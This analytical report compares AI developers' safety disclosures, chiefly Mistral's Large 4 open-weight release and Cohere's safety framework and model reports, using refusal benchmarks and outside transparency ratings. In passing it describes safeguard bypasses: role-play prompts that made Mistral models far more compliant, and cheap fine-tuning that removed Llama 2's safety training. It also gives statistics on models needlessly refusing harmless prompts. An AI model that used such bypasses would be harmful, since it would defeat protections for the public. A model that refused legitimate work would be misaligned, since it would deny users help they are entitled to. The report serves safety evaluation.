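Mistral released Large 4 more carefully. On 6 October 2026 it opened a public preview that customers could use only through Mistral's own servers. Until it released the weights, it planned to red-team the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities". These testers would get the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Franzen reported that Mistral planned to release the weights on 27 October, and it released them on 29 October.

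This is a sensible way to release open weights because, during a preview, the company can still see how people use the model, fix problems and, if necessary, cancel the rest of the plan.

The testers also had the right kind of access, since a less moderated version is close to the "helpful-only" models that leading labs test. If they used it well, Mistral has better evidence about Large 4's offensive abilities than Amazon has published for any Nova model.

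But it doesn't seem to have published that evidence. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. The testers' comments that Stanciuc relays are product feedback about how long the model thinks, and Mistral responded by adding two shorter reasoning modes. A red-team summary would name the testers where possible and explain what they tried, what worked and what the developer changed.

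Mistral quotes the consultancy Booz Allen, which found that Large 4 detected vulnerabilities about as often as other leading cyber models, at an attractive cost. This outside test is useful to buyers, but it is also an endorsement, since it measures how well the model does a job rather than how much harm it could do.

Mistral also kept training the model throughout the three weeks of testing, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. An attack that failed in the first week might have worked on the final version. Mistral may have sent its testers newer versions, but it hasn't said how long anyone tested the one it released.

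Mistral wrote "Weights drop end of this month" in the post that introduced the preview, before the testers could have reported much. It could still have postponed the release, so the announcement doesn't prove that the testing was for show. But it meant the release would go ahead unless the testers found a reason to stop it, and Mistral hadn't said what results would be reason enough.

Mistral did publish one finding. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company observed some cyber misuse in live traffic and was adjusting its guardrails. Mistral deserves credit for admitting this. But it could see the misuse only because the traffic ran through its own servers, and the adjusted guardrails won't apply to downloaded copies of the open weights, which it announced in the same post.

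### How good is Large 4 at hacking?

Mistral reports that, in the preview, Large 4 solved 93% of the 40 hacking puzzles in Cybench, which must mean 37 of them. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite solved four without guidance. With only three puzzles left for Large 4 to solve, Cybench is nearly useless for measuring further progress, and the more interesting question is what the model can do against real software.

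The Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and patching flaws, gets closer to that. One of its tests, CyberGym-E2E, uses real memory-safety bugs in open-source projects. Mistral published the index scores and refusal rates below, and Stanciuc reproduced the CyberGym-E2E results.

| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Refusal of malicious cyber requests |
|---|---|---|---|
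| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | Not in Mistral's chart |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | Not in Mistral's chart |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% | 96.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | Not in Mistral's chart |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | Not reported | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 87% |
| Beam 1.0 | 34% | Not reported | Not in Mistral's chart |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not reported | Not reported | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not reported | Not reported | 51% |

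Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular" (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*), but it came third in Mistral's own chart, behind two Chinese open models.

Mistral's refusal chart also oddly omits Large 4's closest rivals on the index, which are DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and GLM-5.3 Flash. It includes a different DeepSeek model that refused only about half of the requests, which makes Large 4 look very good. Mistral may have used that model because it already had those results, but a worried reader would want to compare models of similar ability.

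Refusals affect the capability scores too. In the preview post, Mistral reported that Large 4 scored 82% on what appears to be CyberGym-E2E, "the highest of any model". It explained that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra got almost no points because they declined the task. As Maier points out, the ranking partly measures willingness to attempt the task, so it is weak evidence that Large 4 is more skilled than either of them.

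For judging risk, though, it matters whether a model will do the task. Someone who can't get past Claude's refusals gains nothing from Claude's skill, but they can use the most capable model that will do the work. Mistral advertises Large 4 as that model for a task that closed models refuse.

### What the 96.6% measures

Mistral markets the model as refusing less, but also advertises the highest refusal rate it has measured among open models. It reconciles these seemingly conflicting claims by saying that the built-in guardrails distinguish defensive work from malicious, offensive work.

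A model can probably recognise some malicious requests, and a request for ransomware is an easy case. But reproducing a vulnerability involves the same technical steps whether the person plans to patch it or exploit it. Often the only difference between the two requests is the reason the person gives, and an attacker can lie about that. The refusal rate comes from the cyber-related prompts in JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, three public collections that consist largely of plainly harmful requests. A high score on those prompts shows that the model refuses people who state a harmful aim openly.

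The 96.6% figure is an average across three benchmarks. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT mostly test what a model will write in a conversation, while AgentHarm tests whether it will carry out harmful tasks with tools. If Mistral weighted the three equally, a model that refused everything on the first two but only 89.8% on AgentHarm would average 96.6%. The AgentHarm score is the most relevant for a model built to work as an agent, but the chart doesn't show it. The caption doesn't give the number of prompts either.

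Even at face value, 96.6% means that the model complies with 34 of every 1,000 malicious requests. Attackers can also retry, and if each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, 20 attempts would give them about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again, but attackers can improve their odds by rephrasing.

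Outside tests give some reason to think that Mistral's refusals break easily. In 2026 an independent tester sent harmful requests to a range of Mistral's models without an added filter. The small models from December 2025 refused noticeably fewer requests than comparable models from other developers. Newer models, including Medium 3.5, refused well over 90% of them, which is about normal. But when the tester asked the models to answer in character, every Mistral model became far more compliant, while most of the comparison models barely changed.

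The test used only 30 prompts and didn't include Large 4. Still, Medium 3.5 refused plain requests at a rate close to the one Mistral now advertises, and a simple role-playing prompt greatly reduced that rate. Mistral could easily run the same test on Large 4 and publish the result.

An older rating shows how much a filter can help. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, rated a November 2024 version of Mistral Large with an output filter "Very Good" on its French-language safety test. To earn that grade, the system had to give fewer than half as many unsafe answers as a reference built from two small open models. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* covers 12 kinds of hazard, from defamation to weapons of mass destruction, and warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is safe, only that the test found no critical weakness.

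As the title indicates, this grade was for the model combined with a second program that checked its answers. A business can build the same combination, but someone who downloads the weights to do harm will leave out the second program, so readers can learn very little from the grade about the model that person would be using.

That person can also retrain the model. As Maier notes, none of Mistral's refusal figures measures how well the guardrails survive retraining. In 2023 researchers used this technique to remove most of the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Large 4 is about 80 times that size, so retraining it would cost much more, but only one person has to do it and post the result.

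Mistral could run a straightforward experiment that is missing from its documentation. It could fine-tune Large 4 on a modest set of harmful examples, then publish the refusal rate before and after, along with the cost. If the rate fell from 96.6% to nearly zero in an afternoon, readers would know to ignore the 96.6% figure. If the rate stayed high, Mistral could make a much stronger safety claim than it does now.

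### The case for giving the weights away

Mistral has a serious argument for open weights, which starts with continuity of access, and recent events have strengthened it. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks, Nolan reports. Stock says that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare worry most about losing access like this, and that once a model's weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". A hospital or bank that builds its systems on a closed model does take that risk, and for a European one the risk depends on a foreign government's decisions.

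The second part is about defenders, and a real attack gives Mistral a strong example. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Hugging Face's staff first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which are among the best models available, but the guardrails on both blocked much of what they needed because investigating an attack looks a lot like carrying one out. They ended up using an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

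Mistral adds that attackers already jailbreak closed models. On this view, strict refusals mostly stop honest people, because attackers keep trying until the model complies.

Maier, who is fairly sympathetic to Mistral, accepts that defenders need a model that will do legitimate work but thinks the argument "cuts both ways", because open weights help attackers too. A jailbreak against a closed model may stop working at any time, while a retrained copy of Large 4 works for as long as its owner keeps the file.

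The two parts of Mistral's argument also support different policies. Defenders need a model that doesn't refuse them, and a company can provide that without giving the weights to everyone. Anthropic offers Mythos to approved organisations for this reason, and Mistral gave vetted partners a version of Large 4 with reduced moderation. But customers who fear being cut off need a copy of the model, because vetted access didn't help anyone in June, when Anthropic had to suspend Mythos too.

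Even then, the customer needs only a private copy of the weights. Mistral could license the weights under contract to banks, hospitals and security firms, which would be just as safe from an export ban as they would be with a public release. Public release mostly helps those whom licensing would miss, including small companies, independent researchers and a security team that needs a model within the hour. Mistral has to weigh that benefit, which may be large, against misuse.

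A stronger defence, also available for Ergo, is that the model adds little to what attackers already have. Two open models score higher on the Cyber Index, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses only about half of malicious requests, so attackers who want help from an AI model have other options. This is probably the best case for the release, but Mistral would struggle to make it because it would have to stop calling Large 4 the best open model for cyber work. The argument also covers only hacking, since Mistral hasn't published the biology or chemistry scores needed to compare Large 4 with other open models in those fields.

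Open weights arguably make a system card less necessary, because outsiders can download Large 4 and run any test they like, including tests with the refusals removed, which they can't do with Claude. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, plans to test it in depth, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026). But the article also observes that opening the weights reveals little about the model's strengths and flaws. Outsiders have to find those by testing, which takes at least four expensive Nvidia processors even for the compressed version. They can start only after the release, when bad results can no longer change the decision to release the model.

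### A framework that never appeared

Leaving the ZIP file aside, Mistral's public pages compare with the nine items as follows.

| Item | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and intended use | Mostly met, with limits on performance only | Mostly met |
| 2. Training data and compute | Hardware given, data undisclosed | Hardware and duration given, datasets undisclosed |
| 3. Capability scores | Met | Met in detail |
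| 4. Refusals and content safety | No results | Cyber only, as an average |
| 5. Dangerous capabilities and thresholds | No results | Cyber scores, no threshold, nothing on biology |
| 6. Deception and misalignment | No results | No results |
| 7. Outside testing | None on safety | Testers mostly unnamed, no red-team findings |
| 8. Safeguards and release decision | Not addressed | Guardrails mentioned, no argument about remaining risk |
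| 9. Published on release day | Yes, for what exists | Yes, for what exists |

Mistral's safety evidence for Large 4 is a clear improvement, but almost all of the improvement is in cybersecurity, which is also what Mistral is selling. It publishes little about other risks. Mistral worked with pharmaceutical and scientific companies, among others, to train Large 4. Even if that work was mostly paperwork, Mistral has an obvious reason to check what the model knows about pathogens. A first check with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, would take little effort.

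Item 2 is better than it looks, because Mistral gives enough detail for a rough estimate of the computation used in training. Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors for about two months, which is about 2 × 10^10 processor-seconds. If each processor managed 10^15 useful operations a second, around 40% of its peak at a common training precision, the total would be about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is above the threshold of 10^25 at which EU law presumes systemic risk, although the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

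The largest gap is Mistral's lack of a published framework, which the table omits because a framework covers a whole company. Amazon and Microsoft published theirs in time for the Paris summit, as they had promised in Seoul. Mistral still hadn't published one in December 2025, and there is no sign that it has done so in the year since. It doesn't seem to have explained why. It may have an internal policy, or one that it has shown only to regulators, but neither would fulfil its promise to publish.

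Franzen reports that Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300. Since a framework can be a short document, lack of staff is no longer a convincing excuse for not publishing one.

Mistral could use the Seoul commitments' definition of "frontier AI" as a better excuse, because Large 4 doesn't match the most advanced models overall. Maier puts it tenth of 23 models on the Artificial Analysis general index. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, claimed only that it was "at the frontier of open weight models", which is a less demanding standard.

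But Mistral's excuse is least convincing for cybersecurity, where the risk is highest. Mistral said in October that Large 4 was among the top five models in the world on the Cyber Index. It ranks that high partly because other models refuse some of the tasks. Even so, a company can't reasonably advertise a model as one of the world's best at finding and reproducing software flaws while treating it as too weak to need a policy on cyberattacks.

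A framework would have required Mistral to decide about this before the release. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which specialised agents probe the customer's own applications for a way in. On Microsoft's scale, Large 4 seems to be at least a medium cyber risk. If the risk were high, the safeguards needed to reduce it to medium would have to withstand attempts to remove them.

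## Does Cohere document different risks from the leading labs?

Cohere mostly does document different risks from the leading labs. Unlike Mistral, it has published a safety framework, but the framework is about the risks businesses run when they use a model, such as treating job applicants unfairly or shipping insecure code. It mentions weapons and self-directed models mainly to explain why Cohere focuses on other risks. Cohere's model documents emphasize the same risks as the framework. The best of them, a 2025 paper on Command A, has a detailed chapter on safety. A year later, Cohere gave away a more capable model and apparently published no safety results for it.

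### Risks at work

Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, the last day of the Paris summit, and linked it to the Seoul commitments. In the announcement, Cohere wrote, "We are not focused on speculative risks". It called this the first published version of the framework and promised updates, but there is no sign of a later version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the framework among twelve such policies.

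In the framework, Cohere separates malicious use of a model from harm that arises in ordinary use. It then estimates how likely and severe each harm would be where a customer uses the model, and gives four examples.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
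| Child sexual abuse material | Someone asks a writing assistant for it | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Someone asks for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the last two as unlikely because employers usually control what staff may do on company systems. It adds that the same model in a consumer chatbot would carry different risks. This reasoning is sensible for a bank's software, since a bank that uses a model to screen thousands of job applicants is far more likely to discriminate against some of them than to have an employee use it to plan a biological attack.

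The table has no row for weapons of mass destruction. Cohere argues that research on these risks is immature. It says studies of biological weapons look only at access to information, ignoring the other steps an attacker must complete, and don't systematically compare models with other tools, such as the internet.

The first complaint is still partly valid, since even a good uplift study usually ends with a written plan. The second is out of date, because Anthropic and Amazon have since reported uplift studies, which make that kind of comparison. Cohere promised to update the framework as practices developed, and the second complaint would be an obvious one to revise first.

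### A bright line that moves

The framework does contain a rule for stopping a launch. Before release, Cohere compares a new model with earlier ones on performance and safety, and considers the model ready if the tests show "no significant regressions". Cohere calls this its "bright line". The chief scientist makes the final decision, with authority delegated by the chief executive.

Like Microsoft's pass mark for MAI-Thinking-1, this standard depends on how good the previous model was. According to Cohere's later figures, the updated Command R+ of 2024 gave safe answers to only about a third of prompts designed to draw out harmful content, so a successor that did no better would have met the standard.

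The rule also does not account for increases in ability. A new model could refuse exactly as often as the old one but give attackers much more useful help with breaking into computers, and this would not count as a regression. The leading labs' frameworks include thresholds to catch this kind of change, but Cohere has no check that would detect it.

"Significant" also leaves room for judgement. Command A needlessly refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a public benchmark, down from 4.8% for the updated Command R+. On Cohere's own set of harmless prompts, the figure rose from 5.3% to 7.1%. Cohere presumably decided that the results were better overall, which seems right, but the rule isn't much of a bright line if applying it takes this much interpretation.

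### From a bias test to a safety chapter

Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, last updated in October 2024, takes its main safety evidence from BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 sentence openings about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies. The model finishes each sentence, and the tester checks whether it writes more negatively about some groups than others. Cohere found little bias and very little toxic text, and Command R+ was slightly less biased than the smaller Command R.

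The card advises against relying on the models alone for decisions about jobs, housing or financial services, and specifically warns about ranking CVs. Its examples of misuse are fake grassroots campaigns, misinformation, and important decisions made without human involvement, but not weapons or cyberattacks.

The next major document, *Command A* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025), went much further. This technical report followed Cohere's March 2025 release of the 111-billion-parameter model of the same name, and it covers safety in five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content.

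Cohere began safety training by removing websites known for child abuse or sexual material from the data, then used a classifier to remove low-quality text. In the paper, Cohere doesn't mention removing material on weapons or pathogens. Next, Cohere trained six specialist versions of the model, one of them for safety, and merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

Cohere trained the safety specialist on examples of refusing harmful requests and examples of answering acceptable ones. The acceptable requests included factual questions on sensitive subjects and harmless requests that only look harmful, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. Cohere found that training the model to imitate good answers was the more efficient way to make it safe, but that training it to prefer the better of two answers was crucial for limiting needless refusals, so it combined the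 two methods. The biggest improvement came later, when Cohere tuned the merged model to suit general human preferences.

### Why a business cares about needless refusals

Needless refusals, or over-refusals, are a nuisance in a chatbot, where the user can rephrase the question, but they are worse in automated work. If an insurer uses a model to summarise claims, some will describe assaults or suicides, and if the model declines those, someone has to notice and summarise them by hand. VentureBeat called over-refusal a "common enterprise headache". Cohere also points out in the framework that over-refusals can be discriminatory, for example if a model refuses to summarise non-English CVs more often than English ones.

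Customers disagree about what a model should refuse, so Cohere lets them choose between two "safety modes", which work through instructions at the start of a conversation. In contextual mode, which a newspaper might choose, the model discusses sensitive subjects and allows sexual content but still refuses to help with harm. In strict mode it avoids all five areas and doesn't swear, which might suit a company giving the model to its whole workforce. Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, made contextual mode the default for the downloadable version.

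For each mode, Cohere used one set of prompts that the model should always answer and another that it should always refuse. The paper gives the needless refusal rate and the average accuracy across both sets, but not how often the model refused prompts in the second set, which can be calculated from those two figures. In contextual mode, Command A needlessly refused 8.3% of the first set, so it got 91.7% right. Its average accuracy was 75.4%, so it must have refused 59.1% of the second set. The table below applies the same calculation to other models, which received the same instructions.

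| Model | Contextual: correct refusals | Contextual: needless refusals | Strict: correct refusals | Strict: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 59.1% | 8.3% | 85.2% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.1% | 10.1% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 21.3% | 84.2% | 10.4% |
| Mistral Large | 50.1% | 8.9% | 70.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54.5% | 10.1% | 57.8% | 1.2% |
| Command R+ (updated) | 32.5% | 8.9% | 52.7% | 12.7% |

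Strict mode works well, and Command A is much better than Command R+ in both modes. But in contextual mode, the default, Command A answered about four in ten of the prompts it should have refused. Claude answered a quarter of them, with slightly more needless refusals than Command A. Cohere treats Claude and GPT-4o as relevant competitors only in strict mode, because it says the modes serve different markets, and this leaves out the comparison in which Command A looks weakest.

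### Adding up the harmful answers

Cohere also tested Command A without any safety instructions, to simulate use outside the company's control. An AI judge measured how often each model's answers were safe. Cohere says it gave the five areas equal weight in the averages, but the larger models' published averages don't match the five figures beside them.

| Model | Published average | Actual average of the five areas | Needless refusals, XSTest | Needless refusals, Cohere's own set |
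|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 90.7% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 71.4% | 77.9% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Command A | 70.4% | 73.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 72.1% | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 49.7% | 54.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 45.7% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Command R+ (updated) | 30.2% | 32.5% | 4.8% | 5.3% |

The likely cause is a spreadsheet error. The paper's table also has a column for relative safety, which is a separate score, and including it as a sixth area gives averages within about a point of the published ones. Command A does well on relative safety and Claude doesn't, so including it narrows the gap between them. Without it, the ranking stays the same, but Claude's lead grows from about 10 points to 17, and the paper's description of Command A as "closely following" Claude no longer holds.

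To measure relative safety, a panel of AI judges compares two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the safer one, or the better-written one if both are equally safe. The judges agreed with humans 77.7% of the time. Claude beat Command A in only 26.4% of comparisons, largely because Claude tended to give vague refusals where Command A engaged with the subject. A customer may well prefer Command A's approach, but the score partly measures quality rather than safety.

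Qwen gave more safe answers than Command A and also refused fewer harmless prompts. Cohere's own prompt set came from attacks on Command R+, so it may be unusually hard for Cohere's models. Qwen and Command A perform about equally well on XSTest.

Cohere reports that Command A gave safe answers to 87.5% of the prompts on child sexual exploitation, compared with 98.5% for Claude, and to 61.2% of those on self-harm, compared with 90.4% for Claude.

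It also tested safety in nine languages and ran a fairness test that is much closer to real work than BOLD. Cohere had the model summarise how well a candidate suited a job, then changed the candidate's apparent race or gender and checked whether the summary changed in readability, subjectivity or regard for the person. Changing the gender made no meaningful difference for Command A or the small Command R7B. Changing the race made a meaningful difference in about 1% of measurements for Command A and about 4% for Command R7B. Cohere notes that most of the unfairness in automated hiring arises earlier, when software picks which CVs to consider, although it says its search model is robust there too.

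Cohere first warned customers about CVs, then rated the risk as high, then measured it. Few developers connect a model card, a framework and a test this clearly. Cohere did the same for child sexual abuse material, but not for insecure code or malware, the other two examples in its framework. The paper has many coding benchmarks, but they test whether code works, not whether it is secure.

### The documents get shorter

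Cohere (2025) introduced Command A Reasoning that August with a short passage on safety and a chart. Cohere named almost the same five areas, with conspiracy theories in place of misinformation, and claimed that the model balanced safety and usefulness better than its competitors. The model could work through harder problems and use tools, but Cohere doesn't seem to have published another safety chapter.

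Cohere documented even less about risk when it released Command A+ on 20 May 2026. Its post *Introducing Command A+* (2026) covers ability, speed and hardware but contains no safety results. It reports that Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of working in a computer's command line, up from 3% for Command A Reasoning.

Cohere Labs' card for the downloadable version of Command A+ has detailed instructions for running the model but no section on safety, limitations or misuse. Cohere's documentation page lists safety modes among the features, mentions filtering toxic content from the training data, and links to a public summary of that data under the EU's AI Act. It has no test results either. Cohere wrote in its framework that it evaluates new model versions on benchmarks such as BOLD and publishes the results, but it doesn't appear to have published any for Command A+.

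| Item | Command R and R+ card | Command A | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and intended use | Met | Mostly met | Uses listed, no limitations |
| 2. Training data and compute | Barely addressed | Data in outline, no compute total | Data in outline plus EU summary, no compute total |
| 3. Capability scores | Not on the card | Met in detail | Met |
| 4. Refusals and content safety | Bias and toxicity only | Met, including needless refusals | No results |
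| 5. Dangerous capabilities and thresholds | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| 6. Deception and misalignment | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| 7. Outside testing | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| 8. Safeguards and release decision | Brief | Safeguards explained, decision not | Safety modes and data filtering mentioned |
| 9. Published on release day | Unclear | Safety results a few weeks late | Yes, for what exists |

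The blanks in items 5 and 6 follow from the framework, but the one in item 7 is more surprising. Cohere says in the framework that outside firms try to break into its software before major releases and that outside groups may join its red-teaming. The break-in attempts test whether the software around the model is secure, which customers need, but they don't show what the model itself would help someone do. Cohere has published no findings from red-teaming with outside groups for these models.

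Cohere has since released another open model, which *North Mini Code* describes as the company's first open-source model for agentic coding. Cohere's framework rates insecure code as a medium to high risk on both scales, so a published rate of security flaws would be most useful for this model.

### Are catastrophic risks remote?

Cohere's argument is a good one for private customers, who know their users, can keep logs, and can dismiss an employee who asks for malware. The early Command models were also weaker than models people could already use. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Command A scored 50.8%, below Amazon's Nova Premier and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4. Cohere had limited staff, so it was reasonable to begin with the risk of discrimination, which can happen every working day.

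Cohere rates malware as unlikely because of employers' controls, but those controls don't apply to strangers who download the weights. By Cohere's own method, open releases therefore need a separate rating, which the framework doesn't include.

The licences for Command A and Command A Reasoning allowed free use only for non-commercial purposes, and businesses had to contact the sales team, according to The Decoder's *Cohere unveils Command A Reasoning, a model for enterprise research and workflows*. So the people who could lawfully use the free weights were, almost by definition, outside the commercial setting that the low ratings depend on. They still had to agree to an acceptable use policy, and for Command A they also had to share their contact details.

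Command A+ dropped the policy for downloaded copies. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use and was a first for the company, VentureBeat reported. By June, people had downloaded one compressed version 86,408 times in a month. Cohere promised "AI independence for all" in its launch post, and in July it signed an open letter supporting open-weight models (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). There are good reasons to support open weights, but if Cohere wants everyone to have its model, its risk assessment needs to consider more than corporate customers.

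Cohere also limits itself to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". But it would rarely observe misuse, because most customers, and anyone with a downloaded copy, run its models on systems it can't see into. A lack of reported incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the models are safe.

Measuring capabilities is a better standard, and Cohere could meet it. A developer can easily measure what a model knows about pathogens or how many hacking puzzles it solves, though nobody can measure the probability that the model will contribute to an attack. Cohere could run quick tests such as WMDP and Cybench on Command A+, with and without refusals. Low scores would be much better evidence for its claim that the risk is remote than an argument about who its customers are. High scores would give it a reason to investigate further.

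The case for testing for misaligned behaviour should be even easier to make, because businesses already worry about the danger these tests address. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that untrusted open models can leak data even when a company hosts them itself. A bank that takes this warning seriously would want to see the same kind of test on Command A+.

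## How do outside reviewers rate the four companies' documentation?

Outside reviewers put Amazon close to the leading labs and Mistral near the bottom. They have published much less about Microsoft and Cohere, which both declined to take part in the most detailed comparison.

Three assessments give figures for the leading labs and at least one of the four companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much each disclosed about one of its models. METR checked which of nine common elements each published safety framework contained, as of December 2025. In July 2026, a panel of experts graded nine companies' safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

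| Assessment | Amazon | Microsoft | Mistral | Cohere | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, disclosure, out of 100 | 39 | Declined | 18 | Declined | 46 | 35 | 41 |
| METR, framework elements, out of 9 | 8 | 9 | No framework | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Future of Life Institute, average grade, out of 4.3 | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 | Not rated | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

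METR doesn't publish totals, so its row gives the number of elements it found. That row is the only one that covers all four companies, and it concerns their policies, not their models.

### Who met the Paris deadline?

The deadline for publishing a safety framework was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Amazon and Microsoft met it, and Cohere published on the summit's second day. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February, which would make Cohere a day late. Mistral missed the deadline, and the Future of Life Institute still found no Mistral framework in evidence it collected up to 3 June 2026.

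Of the 20 signatories, METR lists 12 with a published framework and six, including Mistral, without one. It describes the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework is for AI that runs on devices.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In a press release of 19 February 2025 (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025), the group concluded that most of the original 16 signatories had "failed to live up to every component of the promise", and it named Mistral, Meta and xAI. This finding covers both Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta, which had published a framework that fell short.

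Microsoft's framework has all nine of the elements METR looks for, as do those of the three leading labs. Amazon's has eight. It sets conditions for halting a model's release but not its development. Cohere's has four: protection of model weights, safeguards on deployment, accountability, and a plan for updates. It lacks capability thresholds, conditions for halting development or release, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, and a timetable for evaluations. Cohere does bar the release of a model that is worse than the last one, but METR was looking for a rule that stops a release when dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

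METR records only whether a framework includes an element, so Amazon, which sets one threshold per domain, gets the same credit for thresholds as Microsoft, which uses graded levels. METR says that listing a framework isn't an endorsement. It has also reviewed two of Amazon's evaluations, so it isn't a complete outsider.

A more detailed comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers twelve developers and makes 65 judgements about each framework, or 780 in total. This scoring can distinguish a careful threshold from a vague one, but it can't include Mistral, which has not published a framework. A company that publishes nothing therefore avoids the bad mark that a weak framework might receive.

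### One hundred questions

The Transparency Index is based at Stanford and has run since 2023. For the 2025 edition, researchers asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, each worth one point. Of the questions, 34 are about what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 are about the model and its release, and 36 are about what happens once people use it. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The company then received its results and could dispute them or disclose more.

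The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven, including Amazon, wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, including Mistral and Anthropic, from public sources. They didn't score Microsoft or Cohere. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Wan and colleagues don't say which company gave which reason. The second reason is hard to accept from any company, because the three highest scorers (IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66) all sell mainly to businesses. In the 2023 edition, Cohere scored close to the average of 37, as did Google and Anthropic.

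The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, which was Nova Premier for Amazon and Medium 3 for Mistral. The project's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), shows no 2026 edition, so Nova 2, Ergo and Large 4 have no scores yet.

Mistral's score fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, the largest drop of any company. Amazon slipped from 41 to 39, Anthropic from 51 to 46, Google from 47 to 41 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. It's tempting to conclude that Mistral simply stopped talking. This is partly true, since it lost all 15 of its points for what goes into a model. But three other things changed as well:

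- The questions got harder. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were completely new.
- Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. On average, companies that write their own score about twice as high, partly because they can disclose things that nobody outside could find.
- The 2024 disclosures were about Mistral 7B, which has open weights. Medium 3 doesn't.

Amazon faced the same new questions and lost only two points, but it wrote its own report both times. The two companies probably differ in openness by less than 21 points, though it's hard to say how much less.

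The totals also mix very different subjects. The scores for four groups of questions show where the points come from.

| Points won | Amazon | Mistral | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its data (12 questions) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Risks (5) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

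Amazon did better than Google on risks and safeguards. Google's entry was Gemini 2.5, whose model card came out late and was only six pages long, which makes Amazon's lead less surprising. The two companies got the same result on 82 of the 100 questions.

Twenty questions concern training data, including how developers process and describe it. Nearly all developers score badly on these, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) later found no public summary of the training data for Nova 2. By a rough count, only 15 questions cover capabilities, risks, safeguards and risk thresholds, which take up most of a system card. A company could therefore publish an excellent system card and still get a low total. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Opus 4 extensively for dangerous capabilities but scored 46, less than half of IBM's score.

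### How Amazon lost a point and Mistral won three

Stanford CRFM's published scoring sheets include a reason for every point. One point depends on whether the company measured its model's risks and disclosed the results. Amazon had listed five kinds of risk for Nova Premier: severe risks (such as weapons), harmful content, fairness, robustness and privacy. It needed figures for a majority of them to get the point, but it had figures only for severe risks and harmful content, so Stanford CRFM gave it zero.

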